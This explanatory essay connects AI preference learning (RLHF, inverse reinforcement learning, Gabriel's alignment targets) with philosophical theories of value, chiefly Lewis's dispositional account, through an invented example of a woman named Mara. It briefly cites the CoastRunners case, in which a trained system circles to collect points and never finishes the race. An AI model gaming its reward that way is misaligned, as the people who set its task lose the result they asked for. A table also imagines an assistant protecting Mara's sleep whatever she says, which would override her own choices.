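# Possible desires or considered judgements: what should count as valuable when a system learns human preferences

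## Desires, judgements and learning from behaviour

Preference learning is a set of methods for modelling what people prefer from their choices, ratings or corrections. Engineers use it because nobody knows how to specify in code what makes an answer helpful, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. The methods don't settle the much older question of what makes one thing better than another for a person. Some philosophers think the answer depends on what the person desires, including desires they don't yet have but would form under suitable conditions. Others think it depends on what the person judges worth having or doing after thinking about it. These two views can recommend different things for the same person at the same time.

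Mara, an invented person, scrolls on her phone until one in the morning on four evenings out of five. When asked on a quiet Sunday afternoon, she judges that sleep would be better, and further reflection doesn't change her mind. She has also never sung in a choir or thought of doing so, but she would love it if she tried. Anyone building a system to learn what Mara wants has to decide how to treat her behaviour, which points to the phone, her judgement, which points to sleep, and a desire she could have but doesn't, which points to the choir.

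### Three questions

What does Mara value? What is valuable, either for her or in general? What should engineers build a system to learn about her? People often treat these questions as one, partly because in some theories the answer to one is also the answer to another.

A patient observer could in principle find out what Mara values, since this is a question about her psychology. But the observer would first have to settle whether valuing something is a way of wanting it or of believing something about it.

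What is valuable for Mara is a different matter, and philosophers disagree about how much it depends on her psychology. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) describes the simplest desire-fulfilment theory, on which getting what she wants is what is good for her. Objective theories hold that some things are good or bad for her whatever her attitude to them, so a defender of the desire theory needs an argument to get from what she wants to what is good for her. Heathwood gives one from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that whatever is valuable for a person must connect with something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Many people find that hard to deny. It is odd to claim that something has benefited a person if she is indifferent to it and always will be. Some things may also be valuable without being valuable for anyone in particular, and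 the usual example is the natural environment.

Economics gives an example of how one of these questions can turn into another. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of mind. He measured those states indirectly by what people would pay, with their desires as the link between the two. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself, rather than as part of a way to measure it.

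Engineers also have to decide what a system should learn, and that practical decision does not follow from the answers to the other two questions. Someone can think that sleep is better for Mara and also think that her phone should not send her to bed. In practice, though, the three questions tend to get the same answer. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, reports that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system whose behaviour matches human preferences will also match human values. Li takes this diagnosis from Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who call the approach "preferentist".

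### Wanting, being prone to want, and judging

A desire is a state that inclines a person towards something, whether or not she thinks it good. The most widely held philosophical theory is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), it holds that to desire a thing is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. If Janet has run out of mangoes and can't face going to the shop, she still desires a mango, because she would get one if it were less trouble.

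Critics object that the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. The belief may make her nervous and so dispose her to serve in exactly that way, even though she doesn't want to double-fault. Other critics point out that judging something good can also move a person to act, so a theory that counts every such disposition as a desire can't distinguish wanting something from judging it good.

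Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a further distinction between two kinds of wanting. A person may want something in a merely behavioural sense, meaning that she is for some reason disposed to try to get it, or she may be genuinely attracted to it. It isn't obvious which describes Mara at a quarter to one. She may be enjoying herself, or she may find every video dull and keep reaching for the next. A log of her taps would look much the same in both cases.

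Desires can also be occurrent or standing. An occurrent desire is playing some role in a person's mind now, as when Nora wants tea, notices that she wants it, and gets up to put the kettle on. A standing desire is one a person already has but is not currently feeling or thinking about. Ben has wanted new skates for two months, though for most of that time he has not been thinking about them.

A disposition to desire is different again. It is a tendency to form a desire under certain conditions. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble even though none of it is dissolving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, in its discussion of dispositions, that calling salt soluble is a claim about what is prone to happen in certain circumstances. Mara has a disposition to desire choral singing, because if she went to a couple of rehearsals, she would want to go back.

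Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. If they are right, Ben's skates and Mara's choir are more alike than they look, since each is only a desire that would arise given the right prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the reply that standing desires explain things. Nora notices an unfamiliar tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, and is delighted by it, because she already wants to try new kinds of tea. Nothing similar happens with Mara, who walks past a poster for choir auditions without taking it in. That seems a fair reason to say that Ben has a desire and Mara, so far, has only a tendency to acquire one.

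The desire Mara would acquire is a merely possible desire, meaning one that a person does not have but could come to have in some way. This definition is broad enough to include a case Derek Parfit imagined, in which an injection leaves a person waking every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Almost everybody could come to have that desire, but few would think this possibility shows anything about what is good for them. So a theory that gives weight to merely possible desires has to specify which conditions for acquiring them count.

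Mara might also want to be rid of her urge to scroll, which would be a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. It is easily mistaken for her judgement that sleep is better, but she could make that judgement without wanting to lose the urge.

A considered judgement is a belief about what is worth having or doing, formed calmly, with the relevant information, and kept after reflection. Because it is a belief, it can be false, whereas desiring something that hasn't happened isn't a mistake of that kind. Mara's urge to scroll may be unfortunate, but it isn't true or false. Her judgement about sleep could be false, since it might rest on a bad article about how many hours adults need.

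A theory of value can combine reflection and desire. John Rawls, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, identified a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Her good still depends on her desires, although the theory sounds like an appeal to judgement, because the reflection serves to find the plan that would best realise her "more fundamental desires". On another view, which may go back to Socrates, wanting a thing is the same as thinking it good. If so, Mara at midnight is more confused than divided between what she wants and what she thinks good.

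### How a system learns preferences

Preference learning begins with evidence about people, such as what they click, which of two things they pick, how many stars they give and what they correct. Engineers then assume a choice model, which is a rule that connects what a person prefers with what she does, including the mistakes she makes. They use it to find the account of her preferences that best fits the evidence, and then use that account to steer or train a system. The choice model affects the result more than it might seem to. If engineers assume that people always pick what they prefer, Mara's evenings on her phone show that she prefers it to sleep, but if they allow for weakness late at night, the same evenings may be very little evidence of what she prefers.

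One way to train a chatbot on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives an answer a score, adjusting it until the answers people picked generally score above the ones they passed over. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Li notes that the preferences may come from another language model instead of a person. A person may be reporting which answer she would rather read or which one she judges to be better, but the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

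In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a numerical reward and the system learns by trial and error how to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and infers what reward would make those actions the best thing to do. One use is apprenticeship, in which the system infers what an expert is trying to achieve when she moves a robotic arm and then learns to perform the task to a high standard. The method can also be applied to records of what large numbers of people do, to infer what motivates them.

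The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitating people from learning what they care about. Imitation can at best match human performance. Ambitious value learning aims at an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that a system could pursue it more capably than they do. A perfect imitator of Mara, for example, would scroll until one. To do better by her own standards, a system has to treat some of her behaviour as a mistake, and it needs a model of her mistakes to identify which behaviour that is.

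In the discussion under the post, one participant, Wei, suggested a way to get such a model, which was to learn first how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the rest only from lives of that kind. The post's author replied that this amounts to assuming that people err in everything except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Wei answered that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, too, and the author agreed. Another participant, Lukas, identified strongly with his considered life goals and much less with what an observer would infer from his behaviour, such as a liking for comfort and for other people's esteem. His case is a real instance of the split that Mara illustrates. His self-description doesn't prove that the observer would be wrong, and an engineer could not learn which side to believe from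 more data about his behaviour.

### Choosing the target

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things designers might try to align an AI system with. The table applies each to an imagined assistant on Mara's phone.

| Target | The system does | Mara's phone at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do, to the letter | She said "keep playing", so it plays until the battery dies |
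| Expressed intentions | what she meant by what she said | It keeps playing and stops once she has dozed off |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It serves videos until one, as on most evenings |
| Informed preferences | what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | It may dim the screen at eleven, or it may mention a choir |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | It protects her sleep, whatever she would say about it |
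| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | It acts on beliefs about what is worthwhile, which may favour sleep and also rule out nagging |

Each later item on the list addresses an objection to an earlier one. Literal obedience can produce results nobody wanted. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and it did, including his food. Similarly, a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions avoids this problem, but those intentions can be misinformed or cruel.

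An advantage of revealed preferences is that the evidence already exists, and economists have studied them for decades. Gabriel objects that it isn't clear why they should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they give little weight to the future. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to their circumstances. A person with few opportunities may learn to want little, and a system that satisfies her preferences then treats an effect of her deprivation as if it were simply her taste.

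Using informed preferences would remove the errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. But designers could no longer work only with what they observe, because somebody would have to choose a filter to apply to it. Some bad preferences would also remain. If David Hume was right, a person with full information and perfect reasoning about means could still have any end, including harming themselves or others. Using interests instead deals with self-harm more directly, but it doesn't settle whose interests count or how to trade one person's against another's, so Mara's phone isn't entitled to help her steal just because stealing is in her interest.

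Gabriel favours aligning systems with values, which he understands as principles that can combine some deference to the user with limits on what the system may do. He adds that even if objective values exist, a system would in practice have to align with people's beliefs about them. This raises the question of whose beliefs to use, and he argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral outlooks could endorse on reflection.

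One can reject that conclusion and still accept the list's premise, that choosing the target is a normative decision that no amount of data can settle. Data record what people do and what they believe, and people can be mistaken in both, so Gabriel holds that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". Someone has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data and what counts as an error in it. A team that doesn't choose a target tends to default to revealed preferences, because its logs record what users tap.

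Two of the targets resemble the philosophical accounts of value mentioned at the start. Informed preferences are close to the dispositional account, on which a thing is valuable if people would be disposed to desire or value it under ideal conditions, such as full information or vivid imagination. Beliefs about value are closer to the judgement account, on which considered judgement determines what is valuable or is the best guide to it. Neither match is exact. In Mara's case, the informed preference depends on what "informed" means. She may well go back to her phone after reading the facts about choirs, but she would want to go if she vividly appreciated what singing in one would be like.

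## How a disposition to desire could fix value

On a dispositional account, singing in a choir can be valuable for Mara before she wants to do it, because she would want to under the right conditions. Philosophers often compare value with colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a simple view on which yellowness is whatever has the power to look yellow to normal people in standard conditions, so a lemon is yellow even in the dark.

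The philosopher David Lewis presented his version of the idea in Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with a paper by each of the three. In the reprint, *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), Lewis says that values are roughly what we are disposed to value. More exactly, a thing of the appropriate category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis calls this definition schematic because it leaves five questions open. What is valuing? What sort of thing can be a value? Which conditions are ideal? Who are "we"? And is the connection between the two halves of the definition necessary or contingent?

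Lewis wanted his answers to fit a naturalistic picture of the world, in which facts about value reduce to facts about human psychology. He also wanted a conceptual connection between value and motivation that would explain why people pursue what is valuable.

### Valuing as wanting to want

If valuing were a kind of belief, the definition would be circular. It would explain what is valuable by what people would believe to be valuable, which wouldn't help anyone who didn't already understand the word. A belief might also leave a person unmoved. In *Desire as belief* (2009), a paper he first published in 1988, Lewis defends the thesis, associated with Hume, that people are moved entirely by desire. They are disposed to do what they believe will serve their desires, and without any desires they would have no motive to do one thing rather than another. If so, a theory that connects value with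 motivation should make valuing a kind of desire.

Only some desires can fix value. In a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and fights it but always gives in. He wants the drug and also wants not to take it. He is unwilling because he has a further desire, that the second of these desires be the one that moves him. Frankfurt contrasted him with an addict who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him. In *What is it like to be an addict*, the philosopher Flanagan describes being an unwilling addict from his own experience. He sincerely wanted not to use and told his family and mental health professionals so, but then he used, again and again.

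Lewis concludes from cases like this that to value something is to desire to desire it. His addict desires a high but doesn't value it, because he would much rather not have the desire. He may also have no desire for a sober afternoon but wish he did, in which case he values the afternoon without desiring it. Someone lucky enough to desire exactly what she wants to desire values and desires the same things.

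On this answer, several conditions connect value with motivation. If something is a value, a person who is one of "us" and in ideal conditions will want to want it. If her desires are as she would like them to be, she will also want it. If she wants nothing else more and is competent at getting what she wants, she will pursue it. Any of these conditions can fail, so Lewis can accept that people often recognise that something is valuable but don't pursue it.

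### Wanting to want for the wrong reason

In *Desired Desires* (1993), Gilbert Harman objected that one can want to want something for merely instrumental reasons. In a case of Frankfurt's, a doctor who treats addicts thinks he would understand his patients better if he felt their craving. He therefore wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and doesn't value taking it. If valuing is desiring to desire, Lewis has to count him as valuing it anyway.

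Counting only non-instrumental second-order desires would exclude the doctor's desire, since he wants the craving for what it would teach him. But it would also exclude some of the most familiar cases of wanting to want. Most people who want to want to exercise would like the desire because it would get them to the gym. That reason is also instrumental, yet they plainly value exercise, or at least the health it brings.

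Lewis could relax the rule and let a person want a desire as a means, if the end is what the desire is for. The rule would then include a would-be runner, who wants the desire to run for the sake of running, but not the doctor, who wants his craving for the sake of something else. But the runner then already wants to run, at least weakly, and her wanting to want it may only be a result of that. Or she may want the desire because she thinks running is worth doing, and a defender of the judgement account can then reply that her valuing consisted in that belief all along.

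Other cases fit Lewis's definition better. A father sits through his daughter's school play every year and is bored. He will go next year whatever he feels, so he doesn't need a desire to get him there, and he may have no view about the worth of school plays. But he would like to want to see it. This second-order desire isn't instrumental, and it does look like a way of valuing the play. Lewis's own example of the addict is similar, because Lewis supposes that the addict would hate his desire for the drug even apart from its costs and risks. Lewis can therefore answer Harman's counterexamples by excluding instrumental second-order desires, but he must then give up the claim that his definition captures everything people ordinarily call valuing.

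### What people value, and how they come to know it

Lewis's answer about the attitude largely settles which things can be values, since a value has to be something a person can desire to desire. For Lewis, these include ways for a person to be as well as ways for the world to be. Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022), in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, explain the difference with two hunters, Ali and Hossein. Hossein sees a bear coming up behind Ali and shouts a warning. Both men now believe that there is a bear behind Ali, and their other beliefs and desires are alike, but Ali runs and Hossein picks up his gun. Lewis explains this by saying that Ali now believes that he himself is the one with a bear behind him, which no description of the world from outside would include.

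Desires can work in the same way. Mara would want to be singing, rather than want a world in which somebody called Mara sings alto. Lewis calls such aims egocentric, but he doesn't mean that they are selfish. As Nolan (2021) points out in *What Would Lewis Do?*, concern for one's family, one's country or one's planet and its inhabitants is egocentric in this sense too. This matters for values such as loyalty, because two parents can both value the same thing, looking after one's own children, even though each would have to look after different children.

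Nolan also finds a gap between Lewis's theory of value and his views about right and wrong. Lewis rejected consequentialism as an account of everyday ethics, and he thought that stealing could be wrong even when it would do the most good for people in desperate need. Wanting to want something may explain why someone pursues it, but it doesn't yet explain why she would refuse to steal from a friend when stealing would bring about more of what she values. So even if Lewis is right about value, he still needs to explain what moves people to respect limits on how they pursue it.

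Lewis's ideal condition is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing that is humanly possible. He considers someone with little notion of what it would be like to live as a free spirit, without law, custom, loyalty or love. Such a person may be strongly for or against that life, but their attitude is hardly evidence about whether it is a value. More facts about free spirits might not help much, because the person lacks a vivid and thorough idea of what living that way, and perhaps also not living that way, would be like. Lewis thinks that a person's valuing becomes a better guide to value as they acquire more of this acquaintance, and that with the fullest acquaintance possible it could not go wrong.

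People can carry out a rough version of this test. Svavarsdóttir's (2020) lecture handout, *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes what she takes to be the standard method for identifying basic value. A person gets clear about what something is like, then sees whether her emotional and motivational response gives her at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. For example, someone who reads a long novel about life in a monastery and is surprised to find that she envies the monks has begun to apply this method.

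The condition also excludes the desire produced by Parfit's imagined injection, because that desire would arise without any appreciation of what the dose is like. Philosophers disagree about whether imaginative acquaintance, or any other condition, is enough to pick out the desires that determine what is valuable, as Lewis's theory requires. His fellow contributor Smith (1989) instead used deliberation that follows principles of reason.

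### When people's dispositions differ

Mara's brother, Joe, could imagine a choir as fully as anyone and would still feel nothing. Few people would think this difference needs a theory to explain it, since singing can be good for one sibling and not the other. But suppose they both fully imagine a society in which everyone knows their place and nobody questions an elder. Mara is repelled by it, and Joe finds that he wants to want to live there. Is such a society valuable?

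The answer depends on who "we" are. If the word covers everybody, one dissenter is enough to stop a thing from being a value. People vary so much that perhaps every claim that something is valuable would then be false. If each speaker means only herself, plenty of things are valuable, but people who seem to disagree about value aren't contradicting each other. Jabbari and colleagues illustrate this with Picasso's *Guernica*, which Ali says is beautiful and Hossein says isn't. If Ali means that it is beautiful for Ali, and Hossein that it isn't beautiful for Hossein, both can be right.

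Lewis's own answer is a conditional relativism. If everyone would respond alike under ideal conditions, "value" can mean what all of us are disposed to value, and relativism adds nothing. If people would respond differently, the word applies relative to a population, such as the speaker and others with similar dispositions. Nobody knows whether people would respond alike, and ordinary speakers have never had to decide what they would mean in each case. One attraction of this answer is that people can keep discussing values before the psychology is finished. If their dispositions differ, though, the difficulty about *Guernica* returns.

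Andy Egan tries to avoid it. His workshop handout *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) starts from the thought that in some domains each of us is by and large right, even though we think very different things. According to Jabbari and colleagues, he applies Lewis's treatment of Ali and the bear to judgements of value. On this account, to judge that something is valuable is to ascribe to oneself the property of being disposed to desire to desire it. The property is the same whoever makes the judgement, so Mara and Joe are at least talking about the same thing, although Joe has the property and Mara doesn't.

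Egan explains how they can disagree by adding Robert Stalnaker's theory of assertion, which says that to assert something is, roughly, to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it. When Joe says that the orderly society is valuable, he invites Mara to ascribe the property to herself as well. She rightly refuses. They can't both accept what Joe proposes, though neither has made a mistake.

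Jabbari and colleagues argue that the repair fails. One of Egan's objections to the version on which each speaker means herself was that the same content could be evaluative when one person expressed it but not when another did. Joe would be praising the orderly society when he called it valuable, while his psychologist could report the same fact about him without praising anything. Jabbari and colleagues reply that Egan's theory faces the same objection. Joe might read the report, believe it, and glumly ascribe the property to himself. He would then accept everything that Egan thinks is in the judgement that such a society is valuable, but he would seem only to have learnt something about himself. They add that any answer Egan could give is also available to the theorists he criticises.

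Egan's theory does seem to explain why people bother to argue about value. If Mara and Joe suspect that they have the same underlying dispositions, one of them has probably imagined the society badly, and talking it over may show which. Once they are sure that their dispositions differ, his theory implies that further argument can achieve little. That is easy to accept when they disagree about choirs, but harder when they disagree about cruelty.

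### If people had been different

Lewis's last question is about the status of the definition, which he offers as an analysis of what "value" means, though not an obvious one. Someone might object by asking whether seasickness and petty sleaze, Lewis's own examples, would have been values if people had evolved to value them.

Lewis avoids the conclusion that different dispositions would have made different things valuable by tying value to the dispositions people actually have. When someone says that she might have been taller than she is, she is comparing an imagined height with her real one. Similarly, when we describe imagined people who love seasickness, we judge what is valuable by our own dispositions, not theirs. We are not disposed to value seasickness, so it isn't a value in the imagined case either.

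Tying value to our actual dispositions may achieve little. The lovers of seasickness could have a word that works just as "value" does for us, tied to their own actual dispositions, and they would apply it to seasickness correctly. The theory gives no reason to favour our dispositions over theirs except that they are ours. Lewis admits this, and thinks the device makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. He writes that his theory doesn't quite imply that value depends on how we happen to be, but "it comes too close for comfort". The word "actually" also doesn't help with change over time. If human dispositions drift over the next two centuries, the old and the new ones will both be actual, and somebody will have to decide which of them count.

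One could try to close the gap by arguing that any rational being would have our dispositions. Lewis thought that calling the connection "rational necessity" was only juggling with words, though Smith, who quotes the remark, disagrees. Lewis instead conceded that, strictly speaking, there are no genuine values if a genuine value must be something every possible mind could be brought to value. But he thought that what people are disposed to value comes near enough to deserve the name. He described the whole position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase Nolan quotes.

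Lewis's positive argument for the definition starts from how people inquire into values. In a passage that Svavarsdóttir quotes, he says that we ignore any possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. His theory explains why we ignore it, since the theory implies that "no such possibility exists". Svavarsdóttir doubts that people do ignore it. Someone can care a lot about keeping her surroundings extremely clean and neat, yet doubt that this is of great value. Lewis could reply that she may be doubting whether she would still value neatness if she fully imagined a life with a dustier home and more free weekends.

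He also asked for a detailed story in which some specific thing is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir answers with a theological story. A believer could say that God made a life of humble obedience good, but that human pride leaves people unable to value it, however well they imagine it. We can understand such a story even if we think it false, and that is enough to challenge a claim about what the word "value" means. She concludes that Lewis hasn't shown his theory to be an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* similarly concludes that common-sense commitments about ethics give no foundation for the analysis. This looks right, because believers in the story could be wrong about God without being confused about the word "value".

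### Desires and values in alignment writing

AI alignment researchers have drawn distinctions like Lewis's, as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes did in an online discussion of how human brains might learn what to value. Wentworth starts from reward signals, the brain's counterpart of the numerical reward in reinforcement learning. On his account, a brain models these signals as having an underlying source, and "values" are whatever it takes that source to be. Desires are mostly about rewards that are immediate or expected soon, so they tend to be short-sighted. Heroin produces a strong reward signal, but a person can conclude that the signal is inaccurate and doesn't come from anything she values.

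Byrnes thinks that this picks out desires in general. He uses "desire" for whatever motivates a person all things considered, including something as distant as becoming a father one day. He suggests that in everyday speech, a desire counts as a value only if the idea of oneself doing the thing is also motivating. For example, a man who has slept through his alarm finds the pillow pleasant but dislikes the thought of himself lying there. Byrnes bets that the man would say no if asked whether staying in bed fits his values.

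Another participant thought that the man had two conflicting values, one of them comfort. If someone swapped his pillow for a wooden log, the idea of himself fixing this would be motivating enough. Byrnes replied that "I don't always act in accordance with my values" is neither a contradiction nor a triviality, so people must mean something by "values" that their actions don't determine. The other participant answered that people might only mean that they don't always endorse how conflicts between their values turn out, and warned that people are poor at introspection and like to look good.

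Byrnes's test is close to Lewis's, but it requires a person to be motivated both by a thing and by the idea of herself doing it, while Lewis requires only that she want to want it. An addict who feels no pull towards a sober afternoon, and wishes he did, values sobriety on Lewis's definition but fails the first half of Byrnes's test. Another of Byrnes's examples is closer to Lewis. Wentworth had said that an AI system aligned with a person's values should make sure her itchy nose gets scratched. Byrnes would be just as happy for the AI to stop his nose itching, but if he really wanted children, he would not accept removing that desire as a solution. He would want to keep the desire for children, but he doesn't care whether he keeps the desire to scratch.

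Wentworth also agrees with Lewis that a person's values can differ from anything she now wants, and that she can be wrong about them. But Lewis defines a value by how people would respond to a thing if they imagined it fully, while Wentworth looks for a hidden cause of the rewards they have already had. A system built on Wentworth's idea would have no record of Mara enjoying a choir, so it would have to guess that whatever causes her pleasure in music and company would also make her enjoy rehearsals.

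The two researchers ended closer together than they began. Wentworth agreed that the kind of self-reflection Byrnes described is central to values, especially when a person is trying to tell her real values from a misleading reward. Byrnes added that an action, even choosing what to eat, can appeal to someone when she thinks of it one way but not another, which leaves it unclear what a value-aligned AI should do.

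### Mara's choir

On Lewis's account, singing in a choir is a value if and only if people like Mara, with the dispositions they actually have, would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully as a human being can. Mara would have to imagine the cold hall, the bus home in November, the weeks spent on eight bars of Latin, and what it is like when the chord finally comes right with her own voice in it.

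Mara would want to go back after a couple of rehearsals, but this doesn't quite meet Lewis's condition. He asks how she would respond to imagining rehearsals, and a person can be moved by the real thing after picturing it without interest. Wanting to go back is also a first-order desire, and Mara might come to want another rehearsal the way she wants another video. It seems more likely that she would be glad to have the desire, in which case the choir passes. Her late evenings on the phone probably fail, because the better she pictures them, the less she is likely to welcome the urge. Sleep may well pass, although she doesn't want it at a quarter to one.

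Singing is still a value despite Joe's indifference, as long as "we" means people who are like Mara in the relevant way. If "we" means everyone, then singing is not a value if even one brother would never care for it.

Suppose an assistant on Mara's phone had a perfect model of her and told her, correctly, that she is disposed to value choral singing. She could reasonably answer "So what?" Svavarsdóttir discusses an objection of this name, and the best reply she finds for the dispositional theory depends on why people ask what is valuable. If they only want the right answer, an oracle would save them trouble. But they may ask in order to go through the thinking and feeling for themselves, and then the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer as they start a thriller. On this second view, the assistant would do better to play Mara a recording or tell her when the next open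 rehearsal is.

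## Which possible desires should count

Mara could come to want almost anything under some circumstances. Two rehearsals would be enough to make her want to be in the choir. A lonely winter among friendly believers might make her want to join a cult, and brain surgery could presumably make her want to eat bricks. If a thing were valuable whenever a person could come to want it, nearly everything would be valuable. A dispositional account therefore has to exclude most possible desires. It can't exclude them for having worthless objects, because it is meant to explain worth in terms of desire.

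Parfit's drug, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the best-known example. Parfit offers the reader an addictive injection that would make her crave another every morning. Neither the drug nor the desire is pleasant or painful, but the desire will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She needn't worry about that, because he will give her a lifelong supply, and her days will otherwise go on as before. Few people would accept, yet a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires has to count the offer as a large gain, because it would give them a powerful desire and satisfy it thousands of times.

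Parfit was objecting to adding up desires. He thought a desire theorist could do better by considering only what a person wants for her life as a whole, and most people would not want a life organised around the injections. The case also shows that a dispositional account must specify when to consult the person, as well as what information to give her. Lewis's condition of full imaginative acquaintance excludes the drug if Mara does her imagining before the first injection. But a month later she knows exactly what a dose is like, and she still wants one. More facts wouldn't change that, because she isn't mistaken about anything.

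People ordinarily reject a desire either because of how it was formed or because of what it is for, a distinction Hallvard Lillehammer draws in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*. Suppose a man wants to set fire to his house, and his family is inside. He may falsely believe that the house is empty, or someone who stands to gain from the insurance may have brainwashed him. Either origin would discredit the desire, but people would also reject it because of what it is for, however calmly he had formed it. Lillehammer gave about fifty people cases in which the two grounds seemed to conflict, and found some evidence that they treated what a desire is for as more basic than how it was formed. The survey was small and informal, but its result is awkward for dispositional accounts, which can reject a desire only because of how it was formed.

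### Facts, advisers and imagination

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by exposing them to facts and logic. In this test, a person repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant information she could get, as vividly as possible, and makes no errors in reasoning. Nobody praises or blames her for what she wants. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process or arise from it. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog at four and has avoided dogs since might come to want one after reminding himself often enough how rarely dogs bite.

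The method relies on facts affecting people in the right way, and sometimes they don't. Someone who vividly pictures each mouthful being digested may lose her appetite, but that is not a good reason for her to value dinner less.

Railton instead defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Luke Muehlhauser and Williamson (who posts as crazy88) quote this definition in a 2013 essay on idealised preferences. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. An idealised Lonnie, who knows everything about the real Lonnie's body and tastes, would want him to want clear fluids.

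Lewis asks for less than either of them. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis's idealised person needs completely accurate powers of imagination but doesn't have to know every truth. Presumably Mara could have a perfect sense of what choir practice is like without knowing what the hall's radiators are made of.

### The squash player

Michael Smith adapted a now standard example from the philosopher Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is furious. If he were perfectly calm and rational, he would want to cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. But he isn't calm, and he would hit his opponent if he went near him. On the view that he should do whatever he would want to do if he were calm, he should still go over.

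In 1978, Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to explain something about a person by what would be true of her under certain conditions, while overlooking that those conditions would change the thing being explained. If the player were calm, he would no longer have the temper that makes the handshake a bad idea.

The same mistake can make a theory miss things that are good for someone. Muehlhauser and Williamson imagine a person who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would not want to look it up, because she would already know. Similarly, Mara has a good reason to go to an open rehearsal, to find out whether she likes singing, but a Mara who had already imagined it perfectly would have nothing to find out.

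The usual repair is to ask what the ideal self would want for the actual self. The calm player knows about his actual self's temper, so he would want that self to walk straight to the changing room. The informed film-goer would want her less informed self to check the times. Smith's own account has this form. As Lillehammer reports it, what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do in her present circumstances if she were fully informed and her attitudes had settled into a stable balance. In Railton's definition, too, the ideal self wants things for the person as he actually is.

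This deals with both examples. But in Brandt's procedure Mara herself goes through the facts and ends up with different desires, whereas the adviser is a separate person who knows vastly more than she does. The adviser theory therefore has to explain why Mara should care what this person wants for her, and whether such a person could exist.

### What full information would do to a person

Sobel was a critic of these theories before he defended them. Between 1988 and 1995, he, Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb each argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way the theories require. In one of Sobel's examples, the idealised person has to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like in order to compare them. But after experiencing several, she can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

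The same difficulty affects whole lives. Sobel held that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A woman who has spent thirty years in a convent would experience life as a touring drummer differently than she would have at twenty. Perhaps she could live one life, forget it, live the next, and get her memories back at the end. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out Sobel's two objections to this amnesia model. Suddenly remembering a life may be so unlike having lived it that she still can't judge it fairly. The process might also drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could go through the process and stay sane may be too different from the original woman to speak for her.

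The order in which she learns things may also change the result. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives an everyday example. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so you move there, read Seneca and become friends with her libertarian friends. If you had met someone else first, you might now care about different things. A fully informed person will have read every book and met everyone like Suzy, but her values might still depend on the order in which she did so. The theory would then need a reason to prefer one order to the others.

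Velleman found that a similar problem arises even when a person only has to learn facts, without living through a life. The same facts can move her differently depending on how she learns them. Mara could learn about the choir from an attendance table, a film or a friend who cries when she talks about it. All three could be accurate, and requiring Mara to be "vividly informed" doesn't determine which one to use.

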